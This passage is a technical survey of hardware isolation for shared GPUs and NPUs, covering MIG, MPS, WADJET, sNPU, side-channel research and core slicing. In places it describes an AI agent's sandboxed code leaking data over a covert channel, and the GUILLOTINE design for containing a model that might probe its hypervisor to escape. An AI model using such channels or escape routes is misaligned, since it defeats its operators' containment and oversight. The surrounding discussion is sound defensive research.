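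The command carries one channel number, and nothing in the matrix marks row 17 as belonging to a particular user. Only the server's software tracks which row belongs to which user, and it may change the batch each time the model produces another piece of text. If a bug sent the answer from row 17 to the user of row 18, no hardware check would catch it. The service could run a separate process for each user to give each one a separate hardware tag, but it would lose most of the savings from batching.

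Better scheduling doesn't remove this limit. Shen and colleagues added XSched to Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models, and reduced the 99th-percentile response time of a high-priority model by 30%. But Triton lets operators set a priority for each model, so users who send requests to the same model share its priority.

### A trusted service with an untrusted caller

An accurate tag can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the server's host runs a file-conversion service that uses Intel's copy engine and has access to all four tenants' files. The AI agent's code calls the service to convert the training customer's saved model and put the result in the agent's own folder. The service submits the copy, and the processor fills in the service's PASID. The IOMMU finds the service's page table, which allows access to both buffers, and the agent receives a model it had no right to read.

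Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for a caller who lacks them. Usually, either the service checks the caller's permissions, or the caller passes its own permission for the file along with the file's name. The IOMMU can't use either remedy because the agent's identity never reaches it.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) addresses the related problem of software that is allowed to use an accelerator but submits a job nobody approved. WADJET runs on an FPGA system-on-chip, which combines an ordinary processor with logic that a designer can rewire. The accelerator in the experiment multiplies matrices. To start a job, software writes 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the matrix sizes and the addresses of the inputs and output, and ending with a start bit. The accelerator accepts each value separately and runs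 whatever the registers contain.

WADJET puts a gate in front of those registers and leaves the processor no other route to them. A separate board, the authority, encrypts the complete list of 12 writes together with a sequence number, using a key that the processor's software doesn't have. The gate decrypts the list, checks that nobody has altered it, and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has already accepted. It records the number before writing to the registers. Software can delay or discard an approved job, but it can't change one or run it twice.

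Approving the whole list prevents an attack that separate checks on each write would miss. El-Hadedy simulated 11,000 combinations in which software sent the first part of one approved job and the rest of another. The separate checks accepted every write, and in 8,000 cases the accelerator started a job that the authority had never approved. WADJET's rule released none of these jobs.

El-Hadedy tested the gate on the actual chip with a 30-layer language model that sends 210 jobs to the accelerator in each pass. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It blocked all 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered and all 2,100 jobs that had already run. A formal proof covers cases the hardware tests left out, such as bus errors and writes that arrive while the gate is busy. The proof assumes the cipher is correct and applies to the gate's source code, not the finished circuit.

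The gate increased the time needed to start a job from about 3 microseconds to about 13. The extra 10 microseconds was 0.5% to 1.4% of the accelerator's running time per job. These figures leave out the time the authority needs to encrypt and deliver a job, which El-Hadedy did not measure. The gate used 7.45% of the chip's lookup tables, the small blocks that make up its programmable logic.

The overhead could be much higher on a GPU. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, commands on the GV100 took between 2 and 113 microseconds, so an extra 10 microseconds per command could be longer than the command itself. A GPU version would probably have to approve commands in large groups. El-Hadedy describes an earlier design, Graviton, that checks GPU commands in groups. However, it requires changes to the GPU, which its developers only emulated in software.

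WADJET also depends on untrusted software being unable to reset the chip's logic and load another key, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of used sequence numbers. The prototype relies on the rest of the system to prevent this. The gate fixes the addresses a job uses but doesn't check the data stored there.

WADJET by itself would not have stopped the file-conversion service either. In El-Hadedy's experiment, the authority built every job from pre-registered buffer addresses and matrix sizes that it held itself, so the software could not choose what to request. On the example server, the authority would have to find out who was behind each request and whether that caller was allowed to make it. If it approved the copy only because the conversion service had requested it, the gate would release the job.

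## Dividing one accelerator into separate hardware paths

The physics simulation and the inference service both run on accelerator 5. Their page tables stop each from reading the other's memory, but the two jobs still compete for the chip's multiprocessors, caches and memory bandwidth. There are four main ways to divide these on an NVIDIA GPU. All four keep the page tables separate, and they differ in what else they separate:

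| Method | Do jobs run at the same time? | Compute units | L2 cache and memory bandwidth | If one job crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | No | Each job uses all of them in turn | Each job uses all of it in turn | The others normally continue |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Yes | A job can have a cap, but no units of its own | Shared | The others may crash too |
| Compute-unit masks, on top of MPS | Yes | Each job has chosen units | Shared | The others may crash too |
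| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Yes | Each job has its own | Each job has its own part | The others continue |

### Taking turns or running together

By default, processes on an NVIDIA GPU take timed turns (time-slicing). In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (2025), Bakita and Anderson read the GPU's internal state to see how this works. The chip goes through a list that normally has one entry for each process, and moves on early if a process has no more commands. Only one process can use the compute units at a time, so a job can use the whole chip when the others are idle. But a small job leaves much of the chip unused during its turn. On one GPU, an image-detection network used only 40% of the multiprocessors on average.

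MPS fills those gaps by running several programs at once. A server process puts the programs, called its clients, into a single entry on the list, and the GPU takes commands from all of them during that entry's turn. Each client's channels have a subcontext ID, which selects the client's page table from a shared list of page tables. The ID travels with the commands through the chip. Only the kernel driver can change it, so a client cannot switch to another client's page table.

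Moving jobs to MPS can reduce the time they get. Suppose three jobs each run for 2 milliseconds out of every 6. If the operator puts two of them under MPS, those two share one of the list's two entries and together get 2 milliseconds out of every 4. Their combined share drops from two-thirds to a half.

Bakita and Anderson found that when one MPS client tried to access memory outside its bounds, the error could crash the other clients, even on recent GPUs. If the AI agent and the inference service were both clients, a bug in the agent's code could crash the service, although the agent still couldn't read the service's memory. Clients also share a limit on how many functions the GPU can run at once, so a client that launches hundreds of small functions leaves fewer slots for the others.

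NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives a similar warning about MPS and extends it to time-slicing, saying that both put jobs in a shared execution context. But Bakita and Anderson observed a separate context for each time-sliced process. NVIDIA's narrower warning, that one job running out of memory can disrupt others, is more plausible because time-slicing doesn't divide the memory.

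### Caps and masks

An operator can cap each MPS client at a percentage of the GPU. The multiprocessors come in pairs, and the cap appears to use a credit system described in an NVIDIA patent. A client spends a credit when its work starts on a pair it wasn't already using, and gets the credit back when its work leaves that pair. A client with no credits left can start new work only on pairs it already occupies. The cap therefore limits how many pairs a client uses but doesn't determine which ones.

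This can leave half the chip idle, as Bakita and Anderson showed with three programs that each had a cap of 50%:

1. The first program had little work, but the GPU spread it thinly over half the pairs.
2. The second program filled the other half.
3. The third program arrived and landed on the first program's pairs, which were the least busy.
4. The second program finished, leaving half the chip empty. The other two had no credits left, so they stayed crowded together on the same pairs.

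Caps that add up to more than 100% are something NVIDIA's own documentation recommends.

A mask avoids the problem by specifying which pairs a job may use, whereas the cache masks on the host processor control where a job may place data. Each function that a program launches comes with a short description for the hardware, and one field lists the permitted pairs. Bakita and Anderson's tool, nvtaskset, fills in this field. When they repeated the experiment with masks that separated the first program from the other two, the third program finished a quarter of a second earlier.

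The hardware enforces the mask, but a library inside the job's own process writes it just before each launch. This is enough for a program that has bugs or tries to take more than its share, but a hostile tenant could presumably load NVIDIA's library without nvtaskset's and launch its work with no mask. Bakita and Anderson count protection from malicious programs as part of hardware enforcement, but the mask doesn't seem to provide it here.

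NVIDIA has a similar feature, Green Contexts, which limits work to a set number of multiprocessors. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, note that Green Contexts does not separate memory traffic. On the newest chips they list, allocations start at eight multiprocessors and increase in steps of eight.

MPS also makes it harder to find out where a job ran. A program can read the number of the multiprocessor it is running on, but under MPS that number is false. Every client's work appears to begin on multiprocessor 0. If the inference service logged these numbers, an auditor could not use them to show that the service had stayed apart from the simulation.

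### How MIG divides a chip

NVIDIA groups the pairs of multiprocessors into clusters. The A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has seven, and MIG divides the chip along their boundaries. An operator sets it up as follows:

1. The operator turns on MIG mode. On an A100 this requires a reset, so no job can be running.
2. The operator chooses how many compute slices each partition, or instance, will have. One slice corresponds to one cluster.
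3. The GPU ties separate scheduling hardware to each instance's clusters, and that hardware can hand out work only to them.
4. Each instance also gets its own part of the L2 cache, its own memory controllers, and its own ports on the crossbar, the internal network between the clusters and the memory. Its memory requests therefore don't have to queue behind another instance's.
5. The instance appears to software as a separate device, and the operator gives a container access to it.

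An instance on the A100 can have one, two, three, four or seven slices, and Martín and colleagues list 19 ways to combine instances. The memory is divided into eight parts, and an instance doesn't always get the same number of parts as slices. Two three-slice instances together use all eight parts, so the seventh slice must stay idle.

By default, only an administrator can create or delete instances, and any job on an instance has to stop before the administrator can delete it. An operator can't enlarge an instance while it is in use. If a customer has a whole GPU in a virtual machine, the customer's own administrator can usually divide it. On the example server, the training customer could do this with accelerators 0 to 3, while the operator controls the layout of the others.

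Under MIG, an instance's scheduler has no access to the other clusters, whatever the program requests, so the separation does not depend on a library inside the job. But the containers share the host's kernel driver, and researchers have found ways to leak information from one instance to another.

### Three jobs on one A100

Suppose the operator replaces accelerator 5 with an A100 that has 40 GB of memory, and wants to run the inference service, the simulation and the AI agent's code on it. One of the permitted layouts has instances of four, two and one slices:

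| Job | Compute slices | Multiprocessors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference service | 4 | 56 | 20 GB |
| Physics simulation | 2 | 28 | 10 GB |
| AI agent's code | 1 | 14 | 5 GB |
| Unused | 0 | 10 | 5 GB |

The simulation can now saturate its own memory controllers without delaying the service's requests. If the agent's code crashes, the other two jobs keep running. The agent can start any number of processes, but they can run only on its 14 multiprocessors.

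MIG leaves ten of the A100's multiprocessors unused because its slices have to be equal. The chip has 54 pairs of multiprocessors, and seven slices of seven pairs use only 49. Bakita and Anderson found no MIG layout that used the other five, so turning MIG on makes 9% of the chip's compute units unavailable. They suspect that some clusters have more working pairs than others, and that MIG disables the extra ones to make the slices look identical. On the newer H100, they measured a loss of 6% to 15%, depending on instance size.

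The operator may lose far more capacity to idle instances. Say the inference service is busy 40% of the time, the simulation always has work, and the agent does almost nothing. Under time-slicing, the simulation would have the whole chip while the service was idle and half the time while it was busy, or about 80% of the chip's time. Under MIG, it has 28 of 108 multiprocessors, or 26%, even when the other instances are idle. In return, the service has 56 multiprocessors whenever a request arrives and doesn't have to wait for the simulation's turn to end.

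### How well the partitions hold

Bakita and Anderson tested the methods on one A100. They ran a matrix multiplication on 57% of the chip while other programs kept the remaining 43% busy, which is as close to an even split as MIG can get. They timed 1,000 runs with each method.

When the competing programs read memory at random, MIG protected the multiplication best, and MPS did only slightly better than no partitioning. Masks came close to MIG even though they don't divide the main memory, probably because they followed cluster boundaries, which kept the jobs out of each other's smaller caches. When the competing programs mostly did arithmetic, masks beat MIG on both average and worst times because some compute units were unavailable under MIG. None of the methods slowed program startup or function launches.

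Masks also let an operator give a job any set of the 54 pairs, while MIG offers only five sizes. But nvtaskset is Bakita and Anderson's own tool, and the comparison covers one GPU model and an artificial job they picked because it was the most sensitive to interference of those they tried.

Martín and colleagues measured whether each answer arrives in time, which is closer to what matters for an inference service. They first found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition models could run alone without missing a deadline. Then they ran two copies of a model together, keeping one at that rate while gradually speeding up the other from one image per second.

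On an A100 with two three-slice instances, a medium-sized model missed almost no deadlines under MIG and missed the most when the two copies took turns on the GPU. A large model missed some deadlines even under MIG once the second copy ran fast enough, so MIG's isolation isn't complete. MPS also helped the large models considerably, because the GPU no longer had to switch between processes. The smallest models rarely missed a deadline under any method.

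Confining a model to three slices lowered its highest safe rate in some cases. The rate for MobileNetV2, a small model, fell from 147 to 123 images per second, while ConvNeXt Large stayed at 52. The paper's explanation is that large models are limited by arithmetic. This is odd, because a model limited by arithmetic should slow down the most when it loses more than half its multiprocessors.

In the same study, another partition failed because of a power limit. Martín and colleagues used Green Contexts to split the eight GPU multiprocessors of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, equally between two jobs. Running both jobs at once pushed the board close to its 20-watt limit, so the GPU's clock dropped to about half its maximum speed and the jobs missed deadlines. On the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a larger power budget, the researchers also gave each job four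 multiprocessors but held the clock at the Nano's top speed. Isolation was then nearly as good as MIG's on the A100.

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, tested a voice assistant made of a speech-to-text model, a language model that wrote replies, and a text-to-speech model. In the baseline, each model had its own A100. In the other two set-ups, the language model kept its own GPU and the two speech models shared one, either by time-slicing or as two three-slice MIG instances. NVIDIA simulated 5 and then 50 simultaneous users, and no request failed in any set-up.

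NVIDIA reports about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG, and an AI-generated summary on the same page gives about 0.76 for time-slicing. This is weak evidence about isolation because the language model was the bottleneck, taking about 9 seconds of each request under heavy load, and it had its own GPU in every set-up. It isn't obvious why the way the speech models shared their GPU would change throughput by about a quarter. The summary also lists slightly faster speech synthesis per request with time-slicing than with MIG.

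### Lending idle units on neural processing units

A neural processing unit (NPU), such as Google's TPU, is an accelerator built for neural networks. Each core typically has a matrix engine, which multiplies matrices, and a vector engine, which does most other arithmetic. *V10* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) profiled 11 models on Google's TPUs and found that most used less than half of a core's arithmetic capacity. A language model such as BERT keeps the matrix engine busy and leaves the vector engine mostly idle, while a recommendation model can do the opposite.

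V10 is a design for a hardware scheduler that runs one job's matrix work alongside another job's vector work. It keeps a small table that records each job's next operation, how long the job has been running and its priority. To choose between jobs, it divides the percentage of time each one has been active by its priority and picks the job with the lowest result. If the inference service has priority 80 and has been active 60% of the time, its result is 0.75. If the simulation has priority 20 and has been active 20% of the time, its result is 1, so the service goes next.

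V10 raised utilisation by a factor of 1.64 and total throughput by a factor of 1.57 compared with letting jobs take turns on the whole core. Interrupting a matrix operation takes 384 clock cycles, or about half a microsecond, and the scheduler would add at most 0.003% to the chip's area. All the performance figures come from a simulator that replayed recordings from real TPUs.

The table's rows identify jobs for scheduling but do not protect their data. V10 gives each job an equal share of the on-chip memory and adds that share's starting address to every address the job uses. This keeps ordinary programs out of each other's shares, but a program that used a large enough address could still reach another job's share unless the hardware also checked where each share ends. The paper describes no such check for this memory.

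Neu10, a later design from much the same group, lets a customer rent a virtual NPU with a chosen number of matrix and vector engines. Xue, Nai and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Assisted Virtualization of Neural Processing Units for Cloud Platforms*, explain that on existing NPUs the compiler fixes in advance how many matrix engines a program will use. A program compiled for two engines can't run on one, or use a third that is free. Neu10 changes the instruction set so that the compiler splits the work into pieces that each need only one matrix engine, and the hardware determines how many run at once.

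This lets one workload use another's idle engines. Suppose the simulation and the inference service each rent two matrix engines. If the service has work for only one, the simulation can use the other. When the service needs it back, the hardware takes 256 cycles to interrupt the simulation's work.

Neu10 divides memory into fixed segments, and an access outside a job's own segments causes a fault. The IOMMU checks requests to the host's memory. The extra hardware takes up 0.04% of the chip's area, and the new instructions slow programs by less than 1% on average.

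Xue and colleagues also simulated Neu10 with lending turned off, which they liken to MIG, so their results measure the difference between fixed and flexible sharing. With pairs of jobs that needed different engines, lending made most operations at least 1.5 times as fast. Jobs spent an average of 3.12% of their running time, and at most 10.63%, waiting because a neighbour was using their engines, but every job still performed better overall with lending than without it.

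An operator who only wants throughput should therefore prefer lending. But lending makes one tenant's speed depend on what another tenant is doing, so a tenant could learn about its neighbour's activity by measuring its own speed. Xue and colleagues leave side channels to future work. A fixed partition leaves idle engines unused, but it reveals less about a neighbour's activity.

### An identifier on every line of on-chip memory

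Many NPUs keep data in a scratchpad, a fast on-chip memory that programs manage directly. A program reads a scratchpad line by its position, without going through a page table, so the checks that protect main memory don't apply. If one job leaves data in the scratchpad, the next job may be able to read it. Researchers used a flaw of this kind, called LeftoverLocals, to eavesdrop on another user's conversation with a language model.

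In 2024 Feng, Feng and colleagues, in *sNPU*, proposed attaching an identifier to the scratchpad itself. Each core and each line has an extra bit, which is 1 for secure work and 0 for normal work. Only a special instruction from the secure side of the host processor can set a core's bit. For a scratchpad that belongs to one core at a time, the hardware applies two rules:

- A core can read a line only if the line's bit matches its own.
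- A core can write to any line, and the line then takes the core's bit.

Suppose a secure job stores part of a private model in line 40, which sets the line's bit to 1. A normal job that runs next on the same core can't read the line. It can overwrite the line, but doing so erases the model data and sets the bit to 0. The driver can therefore reuse lines without clearing the scratchpad between jobs or reserving a fixed part of it for secure work. Feng and colleagues report that clearing the scratchpad adds more than 25% overhead when jobs switch often.

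When several cores share a scratchpad, a normal job could damage a secure job's data by overwriting it. The hardware therefore blocks normal cores from writing secure lines as well as reading them.

Cores also send results directly to each other over an on-chip network. In sNPU, the first packet of a transfer carries the sender's bit, and the receiving core rejects the transfer if the bit doesn't match its own. This wouldn't stop the untrusted driver from placing a secure job on the wrong cores, so a small trusted program on the host checks the arrangement before the job starts. For example, it will refuse to load a job designed for a square of four cores onto four cores in a row.

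sNPU checks each main-memory transfer once, whereas an IOMMU would check every 64-byte packet. Feng and colleagues built an FPGA prototype and report that this reduced the slowdown caused by access checks from as much as 20% to zero. The additions take up less than 1% of the hardware.

MPS and sNPU both depend on an identifier that the hardware checks while a job runs and that the job cannot change. MPS uses the identifier to select a page table, while sNPU compares it directly with a label on the data. Feng and colleagues designed sNPU mainly for phones, where one bit is enough to separate a face-recognition model from ordinary apps. The design would not work unchanged on the example server, because the four tenants would need at least two bits per line and sNPU's rules for shared scratchpads assume that one side is more trusted than the other.

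## What divided accelerators still share, and what dedicated hardware adds

Although MIG divides more of a GPU than NVIDIA's other methods do, researchers have found several ways to get information from one instance to another. The attacks described below rely on timing rather than on reading another instance's memory. When two jobs compete for something that MIG leaves undivided, each slows the other slightly, and a program can detect the slowdown by timing its own operations.

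One tenant can use these delays as a side channel to observe another. Two programs can also use them as a covert channel, deliberately passing messages through an effect that wasn't designed for communication. Suppose the AI agent's sandbox has no network connection, but a program in a neighbouring instance does. The agent's code could pass data to that program over a covert channel, and the program could send it over the network.

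| What jobs may still share | What it does | What a neighbour may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Last-level translation cache | Keeps recent address translations | Memory activity, slower translations |
| Memory barriers | Keep memory operations in order | When a job launches functions |
| Page-migration counters and driver | Move busy data from host memory to the GPU | Which program is running |
| PCIe and NVLink | Connect the GPU to the host and other GPUs | When a job moves data |
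| Power limit and clock | Keep the chip within its power budget | Slower work when another job draws a lot of power |
| Memory reused without clearing | Holds one job's data, then another's | The earlier job's data |

### Address translation

GPUs keep recent address translations in TLBs, as host processors do. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that MIG did not divide the last-level TLB on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, although NVIDIA had claimed that MIG partitioned the whole memory system. Each instance also has its own smaller TLBs, which handle nearly all translations, so ordinary programs seldom compete for the last level, but a program can create competition there on purpose.

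The researchers tried this on a commercial cloud that rented out MIG instances. They sent data between instances at up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and at 25,000 while the tenants were training neural networks. At the higher rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second to send, while a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 42 days.

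In a preliminary side-channel test, Zhang and colleagues also identified which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was using, with 100% accuracy. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but they had heard nothing more by the time they published. They built a mitigation and report that it stops the covert channel. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA has since said that it mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper, the generation after Ampere.

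Sharing the TLB also slows programs down when there is no attack. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) explains that each last-level entry has room for the translations of 16 neighbouring pages. When instances compete, the TLB often discards an entry before the program has filled it. Dividing the TLB into fixed shares would prevent one instance from displacing another's entries, but a busy instance could no longer use an idle one's space.

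Virtual machines can have the same problem. At the NDSS security conference in 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang reported TLB side channels between virtual machines that share a virtualised NVIDIA GPU.

### Memory barriers

The second version of MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100 in 2022, is meant to let a single instance serve as a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA states in its documentation that cache side channels are mitigated. Gu and colleagues tested whether the L2 partitions are independent.

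Ordinary reads and writes in one instance never pushed data out of another's L2 cache. The one exception was that the GPU emptied every instance's L2 cache whenever a program in any instance closed its CUDA context. Programs usually close their context only when they exit, so this effect would be hard to exploit.

The researchers then ran a function that did almost nothing in one instance and measured it with NVIDIA's own profiler. The profiler counted about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache when the other instance was idle, and about 43,000 when a program in that instance was launching one function after another.

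Almost all of the extra requests were memory barriers, which make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, function launches and some memory-management calls trigger barriers. Gu and colleagues concluded that a barrier in one instance causes work in every instance's L2 partition. That work slows some of the neighbours' reads by less than 1%, which is enough to detect.

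Used as a covert channel, this carried at most 1,570 bits per second. The side channel is more worrying because language models launch functions constantly, in patterns that differ between models. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launches about 19,000 functions in one inference pass. About 94% of the time, the researchers could tell from another instance which of 20 language models was running. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), they inferred the exact length with 97.4% accuracy.

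These tests assumed a model that answers one request at a time. If the example server's inference service batches 32 users' requests, an observer might see when answers finish but couldn't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG customers are more likely to run small services without batching. Other tenants also add noise. The covert channel's capacity fell to 770 bits per second when two more workloads each launched functions 3,000 times a second.

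The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launching a function doesn't trigger barriers that other instances can detect, so the covert channel works but the attacks on language models don't. An operator who moved from the A100 to the H100 to avoid the TLB leak would therefore have been exposed to a new one. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference.

Gu and colleagues reported the side channel to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA gave no details of a fix for Hopper, but said the newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which makes the signal harder to detect. The researchers also informed AMD because its MI300X can be partitioned too, although they had no MI300X to test. AMD investigated and said it planned to advise customers to follow established practices against side channels.

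Customers can partly protect themselves, but doing so is expensive. They could rent a second instance and issue barriers there at random to hide the real ones, or they could combine a model's many short functions into fewer long ones. Combining functions takes considerable engineering and may be impractical with NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

### Page migration

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core Arm host processor with a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read host memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the chip counts how often the GPU uses each 2 MB range of host memory. When a count reaches a threshold, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU used most recently into GPU memory.

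Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that the chip has 256 of these counters, which all MIG instances share. The hardware assigns counters by physical address, regardless of instance. If one instance uses enough pages, the chip reassigns counters that were tracking another instance's pages, which delays moving those pages. Containers also share the GPU driver, so one tenant's requests to the driver can delay another's page moves.

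The shared counters carried 8,500 bits per second between instances with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5%. Delays in the driver carried 8,100 bits per second, but that channel worked in only about half of the runs.

The driver delays also served as a side channel. The researchers identified which of 20 language models was running in another instance about 94% of the time. When they trained their classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, but this test used only 20 prompts on one small model and assumed one request at a time.

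More surprisingly, they could often tell which of 25 benchmark programs a tenant was running on the host processor, even if that tenant wasn't using the GPU. The best classifiers were right about 89% of the time. The paper attributes this to a lock the driver must take before reading a process's memory map. But each process has its own memory map, so the lock doesn't obviously explain how one tenant's activity delays another's.

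Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell from the counters themselves which of ten test programs was running, with about 94% accuracy, but they had modified those programs to use host memory in a way that affects the counters. A tenant whose data stays in GPU memory would reveal less through them.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers answered, correctly, that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink connection, since the tests used separate MIG instances and the delays came mostly from the driver. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is fairer, because the experiments revealed which model was running and roughly how much text it processed, but not the text.

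Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing the counters among instances and isolating each instance's work in the driver. They didn't build either fix. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine its own driver, but NVIDIA doesn't offer it on Arm systems such as the GH200. Separate drivers might also just move the delays to the host software that manages them.

### Links, power and leftover data

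Tenants that have whole GPUs to themselves may still share the links between those GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) describes leaks over NVLink on a DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. A program on one GPU sent 70,590 bits per second to a program on another, with an error rate of 4.78%. That is more than twice the highest rate measured between MIG instances in the studies above. The paper's side-channel attacks took place inside a single virtual machine, so on the example server they would mainly affect programs that the training customer runs side by side.

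All MIG instances on a GPU also share its PCIe connection to the host. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier attacks that timed PCIe traffic needed a victim that was moving a lot of data because it was either training a model or running one that didn't fit in GPU memory. A model that fits in GPU memory uses PCIe very little during inference.

NVIDIA's list of resources that belong to a MIG instance doesn't include the chip's clock or power budget, so a tenant could presumably slow its neighbours by drawing a lot of power. Martín and colleagues saw this happen between two jobs on a Jetson board, but none of the studies above measured it between MIG instances.

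Leftover data can be worse than a timing leak because it may reveal the contents of another job's memory, as LeftoverLocals did. Partitions separate jobs that run at the same time, but when the operator gives an instance to a new tenant, software or hardware still has to clear the previous tenant's data.

Migration counters on the GH200 also keep their values when a program ends, and the driver resets them only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that an observer could use these leftover values to estimate, to within 5%, how many times another job had accessed a range of memory.

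### A tag separates only what checks it

Even if the simulation's tag were accurate and impossible to alter, the leaks above would remain, because a tag separates jobs only in the structures that check it and use it correctly. The shared TLB keeps one job's translations apart from another's but doesn't limit how much space an instance can take. The host processor's cache masks, by contrast, limit space but not access.

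The L2 cache divides storage by instance, but a barrier affects all of the partitions. Migration counters use only physical addresses, so they don't distinguish between instances. Work from different instances also waits in the same driver queue, and a hardware tag can't separate it unless NVIDIA changes the software too.

The claim that MIG isolates instances is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know which structures MIG divides. Chip makers don't document all of these structures, so Zhang and colleagues had to work out the TLB's layout by experiment. New features can also add shared structures, as page migration did on the GH200, so a test of one generation of chips is weak evidence about the next.

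### Giving each guest its own processor cores

Another approach is to stop sharing the hardware. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the host processor, in response to a weakness in confidential virtual machines. The hypervisor can't read the guest's memory, but it still runs on the same cores as the guest and can interrupt it or watch its page faults. Researchers have repeatedly used such access to extract secrets.

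Core slicing divides a machine into slices, each with its own cores, memory and virtual devices. No hypervisor runs on a slice's cores. The guest's operating system has full control of them until the slice ends, so something other than software on those cores has to confine it. Zhou and colleagues propose two small hardware additions:

- Filter registers restrict which memory and devices a core can reach. They can be locked, so even an operating system with full control of the core can't widen its own access.
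- A secure reset works on one core at a time, so the operator can end one slice and reuse its cores while the others keep running.

A slice manager on a separate core allocates resources to each slice, and starts and stops the slices. The guest doesn't have to trust the manager with anything else.

Because only one guest uses a core at a time, the core's internal buffers and branch predictors don't need tags to tell guests apart. Core scheduling in Linux also keeps untrusted tasks from running on a core at the same time, but they may still use it one after another, and the kernel must enforce the rule correctly each time.

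Zhou and colleagues built two prototypes. One used memory-protection registers that RISC-V processors already have, and ran several isolated copies of Linux. They used the other to measure performance on x86 processors, which most clouds use, but it didn't include the security protections. They report that slices perform like a machine without virtualisation and that the new hardware would add very little to a chip.

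Core slicing also leaves some leaks open. Cores in different slices still share parts of the chip, and the paper cites CrossTalk, an attack between cores, as one that core slicing doesn't prevent. Nor does core slicing divide an accelerator's internal structures. On the example server, the training customer's slice would have its own host cores and accelerators 0 to 3, but the simulation and the inference service could still compete inside accelerator 5.

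How much capacity slices would waste depends on how the operator allocates cores today. Zhou and colleagues point out that most virtual machines on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds already have whole cores and a fixed amount of memory. Putting those machines in slices would waste little more capacity than the cloud already does. The main exception is burstable machines, which are mostly idle and benefit from sharing cores. If the AI agent had four cores and used them 5% of the time, a slice would leave the equivalent of 3.8 cores idle.

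Renting a customer an entire server wastes more capacity than core slicing does. A customer who needs 16 cores of a 64-core machine would leave 48 unused, whereas slicing would let the operator rent them to others.

### Separate cores for a model and its supervisor

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *GUILLOTINE*, propose dedicated hardware to contain an AI model that might try to escape its sandbox, perhaps by studying the hypervisor that confines it. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor and its guest share caches and TLBs, so the guest may learn about the hypervisor through side channels.

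Guillotine has model cores and hypervisor cores, each kind with its own caches and memory. No wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its memory, and clear its internal state. It can also prevent the model from creating new executable code.

To use a GPU, disk or network, the model writes a request to a small area of shared memory and interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if acceptable, operates the device itself. Guillotine rules out SR-IOV because a model with direct access to a virtual device could act without the hypervisor examining each request. The hardware also limits how often a model can interrupt the hypervisor, so a flood of requests can't overwhelm it.

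Guillotine is a workshop proposal, with no prototype or measurements. Mickens and colleagues say it would make a model more expensive to run, but they give no figure. The hypervisor cores can't run the model, so their capacity goes unused while they wait for requests.

Checking each request could slow programs even more, because they normally submit GPU work directly to avoid such delays. GPT-Neo 1.3B launches 19,000 functions in one pass. If the hypervisor took 10 microseconds to check each launch, and nothing else ran in the meantime, the pass would take 0.19 seconds longer. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a whole pass took no more than 3 seconds. As with WADJET, approving work in groups would reduce the delay but make each check more complicated.

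The proposal covers the GPU in less detail, even though GPUs do most of a large model's arithmetic. If two models used the same GPU through separate hypervisors, they could still compete for its TLB. A model could presumably also learn something about how its hypervisor works by timing the hypervisor's replies. Running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores would make this much harder than it is on an ordinary machine, but the two would still have to communicate.

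### When sharing is reasonable

Dedicated accelerators can leave a lot of expensive hardware idle. Suppose the inference service keeps accelerators 4 to 6 busy 40% of the time. If no other workload could use them, an average of 1.8 of the three would sit idle, and the operator would have to buy more accelerators for the simulation.

Whether the savings justify the leaks depends largely on who shares the accelerator. If the simulation and the inference service belonged to two teams at the same company, neither team would gain much by discovering which model the other runs, since it could probably ask. The teams would care more about slowdowns and crashes. A shared TLB can delay their work, and a shared power limit may too. They could choose among MIG, compute-unit masks and time-slicing mainly on performance.

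Side channels pose a greater risk when strangers share an accelerator. A competitor could learn which model a company uses and how busy its service is. Knowing the model could also help an attacker design prompts that exploit its weaknesses. Prompt and answer lengths reveal less, but Gu and colleagues note that these lengths can hint at the type of task. Summarization, for example, tends to have long inputs and short outputs.

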